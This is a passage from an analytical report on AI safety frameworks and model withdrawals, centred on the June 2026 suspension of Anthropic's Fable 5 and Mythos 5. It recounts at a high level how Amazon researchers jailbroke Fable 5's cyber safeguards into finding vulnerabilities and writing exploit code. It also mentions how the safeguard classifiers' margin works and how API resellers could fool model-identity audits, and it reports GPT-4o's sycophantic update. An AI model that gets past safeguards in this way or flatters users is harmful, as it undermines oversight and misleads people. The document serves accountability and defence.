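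| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (2026) | 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta | 2 (2026) | 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 2026 | 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI | June 2026 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
| Amazon | First version | None | – | – | – | – | – |

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments are included. Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened in their latest revisions, and Meta added 57. However, the 75% figure is more relevant to somebody who relies on one particular promise, because new commitments on other subjects don't replace one that has gone.

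Companies' accounts also covered weakenings less fully than strengthenings. On the strict measure, they failed to fully identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that this was deliberate, since the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe the new features they worked on.

The study's main weakness is who did the coding. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the rules, settled the disputed cases. No second person has coded the material. Claude models did all the independent checks, which makes them less reassuring because Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study. Agreement was high on whether a change was material. On whether a company had announced it, the two additional models' agreement with Zhu was only 0.59 and 0.60 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 usually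 required for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partially announced, which affects the strict measure much more than the lenient one. In the sample the two models coded, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under their codes, against 58% under Zhu's. An error of that size would not change the broad finding.

Zhu treats Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause commitments as announced, because the company explained it at length. In its February post, Anthropic discusses the difficulty of meeting its commitments alone, but doesn't mention withdrawing a released model or the procedures for restricting access in an emergency. A reader would have to compare the two policies to discover that Anthropic had removed both.

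As a remedy, Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, would do most of this automatically. Zhu also traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which is not among the 12 pairs. The redline showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for version 2.2 and for every version after 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself, which removed the withdrawal clause.

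## When models have been withdrawn or restricted

Anthropic cut off all customers' access to two newly released models less than four months after it removed the withdrawal clause from its safety framework. The US government had ordered it to do so after learning of a jailbreak in one of the models. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first time a government's intervention suspended general access to a model. Other companies have rolled back or restricted models since 2025, for very different reasons. These cases give some idea of how withdrawals happen and whether the promises in safety frameworks play any part.

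### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of approved organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected.

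Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

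The rest happened on Friday, June 12 (Eastern Time):

- At 1 p.m., by the account of an Anthropic source, the government phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic therefore left both models running past the 90-minute deadline. It switched them off less than five hours after the legally binding letter.

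Lutnick demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, but he did not order a shutdown. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, quotes the demand. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the requirement. He imposed it through an export control, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented use of such controls.

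According to the law firm Steptoe, US law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to that person's home country, even if the person is in the United States. The export order therefore covered customers abroad, foreign nationals in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

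The government had ordered a restriction, but Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models because it did not know which of its customers were US nationals. With that information, it could have kept serving them. A developer that wants to be able to restrict a model in an emergency, rather than withdraw it, needs to collect the relevant facts about its users beforehand, though nationality is difficult to collect from hundreds of millions of people.

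### Conflicting accounts of the talks

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports this claim and Sacks's statement that the administration acted reluctantly. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking gives a similar account, but a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

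The length of the talks is also in dispute. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a Politico report that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. The source familiar with Anthropic who spoke to Herrera and Nolan said the government gave no sign before its warning on Friday that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and most come from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome. But both sides agree that officials first asked Anthropic to act, and that Anthropic thought the finding was minor.

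The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

Some weeks before the June release, the government had asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access to an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to the company. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls then, while Anthropic's side said it had revoked the access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's report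 may have brought forward a decision some officials already wanted.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the official explanation in July. He told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other departments reviewed the decision, because Kessler considered such a review unnecessary for this kind of letter. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

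Even after the official in charge had testified, it's still unclear which of several concerns made the government act.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials maintained that this gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none reached the level Mythos had set.

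This position had some basis. Anthropic had said that models of this class had hacking skills too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was such a model with safeguards added. If those safeguards failed, even on something small, it was reasonable to ask what else they would let through. Steptoe quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, as saying that he agreed with the administration.

Anthropic answered that weaker models could do the same things. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It tested at least eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and all of them could also produce the code for exploiting the one vulnerability. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart.

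Anthropic also explained why its safeguards would block something harmless. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and replies. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything harmful. It calls this a safety margin and says the Amazon technique reached only that margin.

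Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask, and that the government's response did not match the findings. A group of security leaders also signed an open letter urging the administration to lift the controls.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It is weaker evidence about what someone else could have obtained with more time. The UK AI Security Institute's red team, for example, considerably extended its own jailbreak of Fable 5 within days. But nobody in government has publicly shown that Amazon's technique led any further, and Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence before the shutdown. Anthropic was probably right about this particular finding,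 but that doesn't settle whether the safeguards were good enough for the model behind them.

### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without an agreement. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think no developer can currently build such safeguards.

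The government then lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the permission covered foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On July 1, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms, 19 days after the shutdown, and the cloud companies restored it soon afterwards. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved partners.

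Fable 5 came back with tighter limits. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users were complaining within days about restricted coding tasks and refusals on basic biology questions.

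O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that outsiders test a model before it returns to service, and CAISI did test Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, specialists in the Commerce Department thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted the department's order.

The return also came with conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic can rewrite its safety framework without outside consent, but it made these commitments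 to an official who can block its sales.

### Whether Anthropic's framework required a withdrawal

Anthropic didn't mention its Responsible Scaling Policy in its June 12 statement or its June 30 explanation. The version then in force had no clause requiring the company to withdraw a released model. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases by the leading developers.

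The older version 2.2 might not have helped either. Its emergency procedures covered a severe jailbreak only if nothing else could mitigate it. Anthropic did not consider this jailbreak severe and eventually mitigated it by training a classifier. But an official could have read the same text and concluded that the procedures applied, because on June 12 the jailbreak worked and the new classifier did not yet exist. The text did not define "severe" or limit how long a fix could take.

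Anthropic's warning about stopping all releases is a valid objection to a trigger that any jailbreak could meet. Suppose a released model has a 20% chance each month of suffering a new narrow jailbreak. The chance of getting through a year without one is 0.8¹², or about 7%, so a company with this trigger would withdraw about 93% of its models within a year. The 20% is invented, but Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks. A workable trigger has to apply only to the few serious ones.

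### Four criteria for severity

As part of its return to the market, Anthropic proposed a way to make that separation. It had begun work on a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, arguing that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge which jailbreaks deserve an urgent response. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The first two concern what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could cause harm in practice. The last column shows how they apply to the June finding.

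| Criterion | Low score | High score | The June finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack | Low on Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try | Possibly high, since Anthropic called the technique simple |
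| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online | Unclear; specialists found it within days of release |

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the full scheme. IT Brief describes it as a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

The work has since moved to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November 2026 the Forum released the first version of its own framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it aims to provide a common method for measuring attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams already use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

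A shared scale would let companies write much better triggers. A company could promise to withdraw a model if a level 4 jailbreak remains unblocked after 24 hours, rather than promising to restrict access after a "severe" one. The June dispute would also have been easier to follow, because the two sides would have had to argue mainly about capability gain, which anyone with access to the prompts and a few other models can test.

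The most important question left open would be what a company does once it has a score. Anthropic says that for the most severe class, it will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations once it has confirmed the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Even then, Anthropic has not committed to withdrawing the model, because a mitigation could be a new filter. Anthropic would also confirm the severity itself.

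Scores can mislead, depending on how a company combines them. For example, a company might score each criterion from 0 to 4 and take the average. A well-known, easy-to-use technique that reveals nothing useful would get 0, 0, 4 and 4, for an average of 2. A technique that unlocks expert help with every kind of attack, but is hard to find and use, would get 4, 4, 0 and 0, which also averages 2. Few people would want the same response to both. A company might do better to consider capability gain first and use the other criteria only to decide how fast to act.

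Capability gain is also measured against what else is available. This makes sense for a single company, because withdrawing a model achieves little if attackers can switch to an equally good one. But if four companies sell equally capable models with equally bad flaws, each can point to the other three to justify giving its own jailbreak a low score, and all four models stay on the market. The score also falls as competitors release stronger models, even though an attacker can do just as much damage as before.

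A scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks covers only one kind of danger. Most of the other models that companies have restricted or rolled back did something harmful without anyone bypassing a safeguard.

### Rollbacks and restrictions at other companies

Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 and Meta withdrew Galactica in 2022, before safety frameworks existed. In the later cases, people relied much more on the products.

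In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to roll it back on April 28. The company later said that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it went ahead because formal tests looked fine and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. The rollback went smoothly because a good earlier version existed and most customers were glad to have it back.

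OpenAI met more resistance that August, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's personality. Chief executive Sam Altman said the next day that paying subscribers could have it back, and it returned within days. OpenAI had not removed the model for safety reasons, so it lost little by restoring it, and it might well hold out longer in an emergency. But the protest shows how quickly users can put pressure on a company that takes away a model they like. A safety withdrawal could meet similar pressure, because most users would not have seen any sign of the danger themselves.

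In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models, had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out models. The company said it had never meant Gemma to answer the public's factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers through its API. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could also keep using them.

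In January 2026, xAI restricted the image tools of its chatbot Grok after people had used them to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The company first reserved some image functions on its social network, X, for paying subscribers, which mostly changed who could make such pictures. A few days later, while regulators in several countries were investigating, X announced that it had stopped all users from using Grok to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

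### The cases side by side

The table covers the same points for each case. It lists Anthropic's removal of the telecommunications company as a separate case because the cause and scope were different.

| Case | What set it off | Who decided | Time to act | What the company pulled | Framework cited as the reason | How access returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattering, harmful answers | OpenAI | 3 days | One update | No | OpenAI restored the earlier version |
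| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | OpenAI | Same day, as planned | The model in ChatGPT | No | Back for subscribers within days, after protests |
| Gemma, 2025 | A false allegation about a senator | Google, after her complaint | Days | Access through AI Studio | No | Developers never lost API access |
| Grok image tools, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | xAI, under pressure from regulators | About two weeks | Some image functions | No | The tools continued with limits |
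| Mythos for one telecoms company, 2026 | Suspected ties to China | Anthropic, at the government's request | "Quickly", by one account | One customer's access | No | No return reported |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak, and possibly other concerns | US Commerce Department | Under 5 hours from the order | Both models, for everyone | No | In stages, after 14 to 19 days |

None of the six withdrawals or restrictions was made because of a promise in a safety framework. This doesn't mean that companies broke six promises, because safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, and mostly don't cover flattery, defamation or sexual images. Only the two Anthropic cases involved the kind of risk that a framework covers, and in both the government asked for action before Anthropic had decided that any was needed. The promises to withdraw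 a model have therefore hardly been tested.

The June suspension is also the only case in which a company ended all outside access to a released model for safety or security reasons. It was the fastest emergency response with a known time, although it affected far more people than Google's removal of Gemma from one website. Switching off a hosted model takes hours at most, and companies spend the rest of the response time deciding whether to do it. In June, an outside order with penalties attached shortened that decision considerably.

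The safety decisions that made news later in 2026 were mostly about models that the public could not yet use. In September OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as the company put it in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he also moved the early training of the next model from November to January, and said the delay was a precaution and not a response to any particular security or safety problem. Anthropic's already released models stayed on sale. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that it paused a model built for long tasks that only its own staff had been using.

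Governments have also told their own agencies and suppliers to stop using a model. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes US orders, one published in October, that exclude products by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal procurement. DeepSeek did not withdraw anything, and private users can still run its open models.

Companies now seem readier to hold back a new model than to take an old one away, even though Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly.

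### The cases nobody sees

In all six cases, somebody acted and the public found out, which limits what the cases can show. If a jailbreak met a company's own trigger and the company did nothing, there would be no announcement and no gap in service for a journalist to notice.

Measuring how often companies keep promises to withdraw models requires a count of the times the triggers in their frameworks were met, and companies don't publish one. Suppose the triggers were met ten times over two years and companies acted twice. Someone who collected news of withdrawals would find two, the same number as if the triggers had been met only twice and companies had acted both times. Companies would have kept their promises 20% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second.

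There is some reason to think such occasions could arise. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four released models under identical conditions in July 2026, and reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two were far easier to break than Fable 5. This result doesn't show that the developer of either model had its trigger met or failed to respond.

The sample also misses actions that companies may take without explaining them publicly, such as closing the accounts of a few dangerous users, tightening a filter or retiring an old model early. Some of these steps may follow from a safety framework that the company never cites. Others may be substitutes for a withdrawal that the framework required, and outsiders could not tell the two apart.

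## What outsiders can check without the company's help

Outsiders can check some parts of a company's promise to withdraw a model by running a short script, at a cost of a few cents. They can't check other parts at all, because they see only the company's products and public statements.

### Six claims in one promise

A company could promise that, after a severe jailbreak, it will withdraw the model, move its customers to an older one, stop its own staff from using the withdrawn model, and delete that model's weights. This would be a fuller promise than any in the frameworks above. Anyone verifying that the company kept it would have to establish six claims.

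| Claim | What an outsider can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger occurred | Jailbreaks that outsiders find or publish | Private reports, internal tests, and the company's view of how serious they are |
| Public access ended | Whether requests fail on each platform that sold the model | Little, for someone with accounts on all of them |
| No customer kept access | Whether the testers' own accounts still work | Private arrangements with particular customers |
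| The replacement is the model the company names | Whether its replies match replies collected earlier from that model | Small changes, and occasional use of a different model |
| Internal use stopped | Almost nothing, unless staff mention it | What the company runs on its own servers |
| The company deleted the weights | Nothing | Every remaining copy |

Outsiders might by chance disprove the claims about internal use and deletion, but they can't confirm them. Fable 5's return in July showed that Anthropic still had the weights. If the model had never come back, outsiders could not have known whether the weights still existed.

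### Why inaction is hard to interpret

Outsiders can easily see when a company withdraws a model, but if the model stays on sale, they can't tell whether no qualifying incident has occurred or the company ignored one.

A track record without withdrawals is limited evidence of whether a company keeps its promises. Suppose a trigger has a 10% chance of occurring in any given year. A company that always keeps its word has a 90% chance of going a year without a withdrawal, and a company that never keeps its word is certain to. One year without a withdrawal is therefore almost no evidence either way. Ten such years in a row have a 35% chance at the honest company (0.9¹⁰) and are certain at the other, which is some reason for suspicion. But if the trigger has only a 1% chance each year, the honest company has a 90% chance of going ten years without a withdrawal, so the record is again almost no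 evidence. Nobody outside the company knows which of these rates is closer to the truth.

Outsiders can check a withdrawal promise themselves when they can test for the incident that triggers it. A researcher who finds a jailbreak, for example, can report it and try it again a week later to see whether the model is still on sale and still vulnerable. Anthropic has made this somewhat easier by opening a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, and by creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A researcher who reports a jailbreak there knows when the company received it. If Anthropic had promised to withdraw the model after a jailbreak of a certain published severity, the researcher could come close to proving a breach. It has made no such promise, so for now the researcher could only show that a fix was slow.

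But many findings never become public. If Amazon had told only Anthropic about its jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic had quietly trained its new classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale, outsiders wouldn't have known there was a decision to make about withdrawing the model.

### Testing whether a model is still available

The easiest thing for outsiders to check is whether public access has ended. A script can send the model a short request at regular intervals and record whether it gets a reply or an error. The tester can also send a request to another of the company's models through the same account. If that request succeeds while the one to the withdrawn model fails, the cause isn't an unpaid bill or a broken connection.

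An independent monitor tried Fable 5 once a minute during the June suspension and still recorded it as offline on June 20. By then, some websites had reported that the model was back. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls* (2026) dated the return to about June 18 and listed nationality-based controls as confirmed, but noted that the links to all its primary sources were broken. It also repeated developers' complaints about how the restored model behaved. Access did not return until July 1, when it was restored to users worldwide, and anyone could have caught the mistake by sending the model a single request on June 18.

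The monitor's record has limits too. Since cloud partners may still be selling the model, a tester needs accounts with each of them, ideally in each region. A reply also doesn't prove it came from the named model. A script that checks only whether text came back would count Opus 4.8's answers to blocked requests as Fable 5's.

If a monitor sends a request every minute from the same account and all 1,440 requests in a day fail, this shows only that the account has lost access.

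### How many accounts to test

To find out whether other customers kept access, testers need many accounts. If a share *f* of accounts still work and testers try *n* accounts picked at random, each one has a 1 − *f* chance of having lost access. The chance that all of them have lost it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one that still works is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of accounts with access | Accounts tested | Chance of noticing |
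|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, if a fraction *f* of accounts can still use the withdrawn model, outsiders must test about 3/*f* accounts for a 95% chance of finding one that can. If 1% of accounts still have access, that means testing 300. A newspaper could recruit that many volunteers in an afternoon, enough to expose a company that had cut off only its casual users. If only 0.01% have access, the test would take 30,000 volunteers, and recruiting them would be a serious project.

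All this assumes that the tested accounts are a random sample. A company that makes exceptions will choose the customers by hand, probably large or sensitive ones, and an account that a tester opened last week won't be among them. In late June, when only selected US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, testers could have opened 30,000 new accounts without finding one that could use it. Outsiders know about this exception because Anthropic announced it.

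Better sampling helps a little. Suppose a company has 100 million accounts and lets 100 of them keep a withdrawn model. Testers sampling all accounts at random would need to check about three million for a 95% chance of finding an exception. If they correctly guess that all the exceptions are among the company's 10,000 largest customers, they would need to check only about 300 of those customers, chosen at random, for the same chance. But customers who kept access have a strong reason not to take part, and their contracts may forbid them to talk about it. Access logs would show whether anyone still had the model, but only the company and its cloud partners have those logs.

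### Working out which model is answering

After a rollback, outsiders can identify which model is answering only from its replies. Asking the model for its name is unreliable, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this and other simple checks can fail. Most of the research is about resellers who charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one, but the statistical problem is the same.

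Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two piles of text. One comes from a source that the tester trusts, and the other from the endpoint in question, meaning the address that answers requests. The tester sends both the same prompts, then counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). If one model wrote both piles, replies from different piles should match each other about as often as replies from the same pile. The distance between the piles is

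average matches within pile A + average matches within pile B − 2 × average matches across the piles.

If replies match in 12 places within each pile but only 8 across the piles, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 8. If they also match in 12 places across the piles, the distance is 0. The distance varies randomly, so the tester also works out how large a distance a single model would produce by chance.

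This test detected altered versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. The alterations included watermarking (hiding a statistical pattern in the text) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money). Quantization to 16 bits, the mildest kind, was much harder to detect. The test caught every complete swap of one model for another, except swaps between Llama models, where it caught about three in four.

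Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Quantization or a badly implemented setting could also cause a difference, so the results don't show that the sellers were cheating.

To recognise a withdrawn model under a new name, an outsider needs replies known to come from the original for comparison. Meta publishes its weights, so a tester can generate these replies at any time. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do this for Claude or GPT, so an outsider has to collect the replies from the company's own service before it withdraws the model.

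### Fingerprints from simple choices

Newer methods have made such samples very cheap to collect. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model.

Suppose a tester asks a trusted endpoint and a suspect one to name a colour 50 times each. The trusted one picks blue 30 times, green 15 times and red 5 times, and the suspect one picks blue 15 times, green 15 times and red 20 times. If a single model had given all 100 answers, the best estimate for each endpoint would be 22.5 blue, 15 green and 12.5 red. The chi-squared statistic takes each gap between an actual and an estimated count, squares it, divides it by the estimate and adds up the results. Blue contributes 5, green 0 and red 9, for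 a total of 14. A single model would produce a total that high less than once in a thousand tries. The real test uses five such questions and combines the results in a way that can still detect one very clear difference when the other four are unclear.

Miao and colleagues record a model's fingerprint by sending 5,000 requests to a trusted endpoint, which cost between 6 and 96 cents for the four models they priced. A later audit takes 250 requests and costs less than 5 cents. They tested every pairing of 16 current models, including Claude and GPT models, and on average the evidence clearly indicated a swap in all 240 cases, even between closely related models. In simulations, ten answers to each question were enough to identify the substitute among 15 candidates 99.9% of the time. A university or newspaper could therefore keep a library of fingerprints for about a dollar per model and check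 after a rollback whether the product matches the older model.

In May, a method that asks questions near the edge of what a model knows did equally well. *KBF* (2026) reports that it caught all 155 of the substitutions that would save a reseller money, across 16 endpoints, and raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. That is a small sample of controls, since a test that wrongly flags one honest endpoint in six would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 16.

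Outsiders can also watch one endpoint for changes over time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts at which a model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, because even a slight change to the model can then alter which token is more likely. They report that this costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods. It could show when a company changed a product, even if the company never announced the change, but not what changed or why.

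### Where the identity tests fail

A seller can mix models by sending some requests, rather than all, to a different one. If it diverts one request in ten, nine-tenths of the replies still come from the advertised model, which makes the change harder to detect. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *API-TAIL*. They run a copy of the advertised model and measure how unlikely that model would be to write each reply. After correcting for differences in how sellers configure the model, they count the replies that remain very unlikely. In one setup, more than seven such replies out of 200 counted as evidence of mixing.

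The table shows how often the test detected that another model was secretly answering some of the requests meant for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. Each audit used 200 requests with fairly long replies.

| Model secretly answering | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
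| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside seller | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The previous release is the hardest model to detect, and it is also the one a company would most likely roll back to. Outsiders could probably confirm that a company has moved everybody to the older model, since fingerprints distinguish related models well when the swap is complete. They would find it much harder to notice if a small share of requests still went to the newer one. This test can't be used on Claude or GPT because the tester needs the weights. Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, on short replies with 10% mixing, and neither test detected the mixing.

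False alarms are also a problem, and they are most likely just after an incident, because a company that has found a dangerous flaw will probably add filters or new standing instructions. These change a model's replies without changing the model. When Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a persona or a long irrelevant introduction, their test reported a different model in every audit. Even small changes, such as a one-line neutral instruction, set off some false alarms. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that is better at distinguishing a replaced model from the same model with different settings or instructions. In one experiment, it flagged 78% of complete swaps and hardly reacted to a change in temperature, which controls how random the replies are but is only one of many settings.

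A cheating seller can also watch for the test. Someone who asks for a random colour 50 times in a row is easy to spot, and the seller can send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but the tester again needs a copy of the genuine model. Its test was the other older one that found nothing in the comparison by Mei and colleagues.

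For these reasons, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, found that the models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed measurably from the official versions. The paper also warns against treating a pass as proof that the service is honest.

How much this matters depends on who might be cheating. An unofficial reseller makes money on every request it answers with a swapped model and has little reputation to lose. A large developer that secretly kept serving a model it had publicly withdrawn would risk a scandal for modest revenue, and some of its staff would know. It seems more likely to leave the model running by accident, for example by forgetting to update a cloud region. The tests are good at catching such mistakes because nobody is trying to hide them.

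### What hardware could prove

The guesswork comes from having only the replies to go on. Hardware attestation would replace it with a signed statement from the chip that runs the model. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. Cai and colleagues discuss these as a way to prove which model a seller is running. The check would work roughly like this:

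1. When it releases a model, the company publishes a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash.
2. The sealed area loads the weights and computes the hash for itself.
3. A customer sends a fresh random number, so that the seller can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
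5. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with the published one.

The replies also have to come over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area. Otherwise the seller could attest to one model and answer with another.

This only loosely counts as checking without the company's help, because the company has to set it up beforehand, which costs money and reduces performance somewhat. Once it is running, anyone can check without asking permission. Mathematical proofs are another option and need no special chip, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

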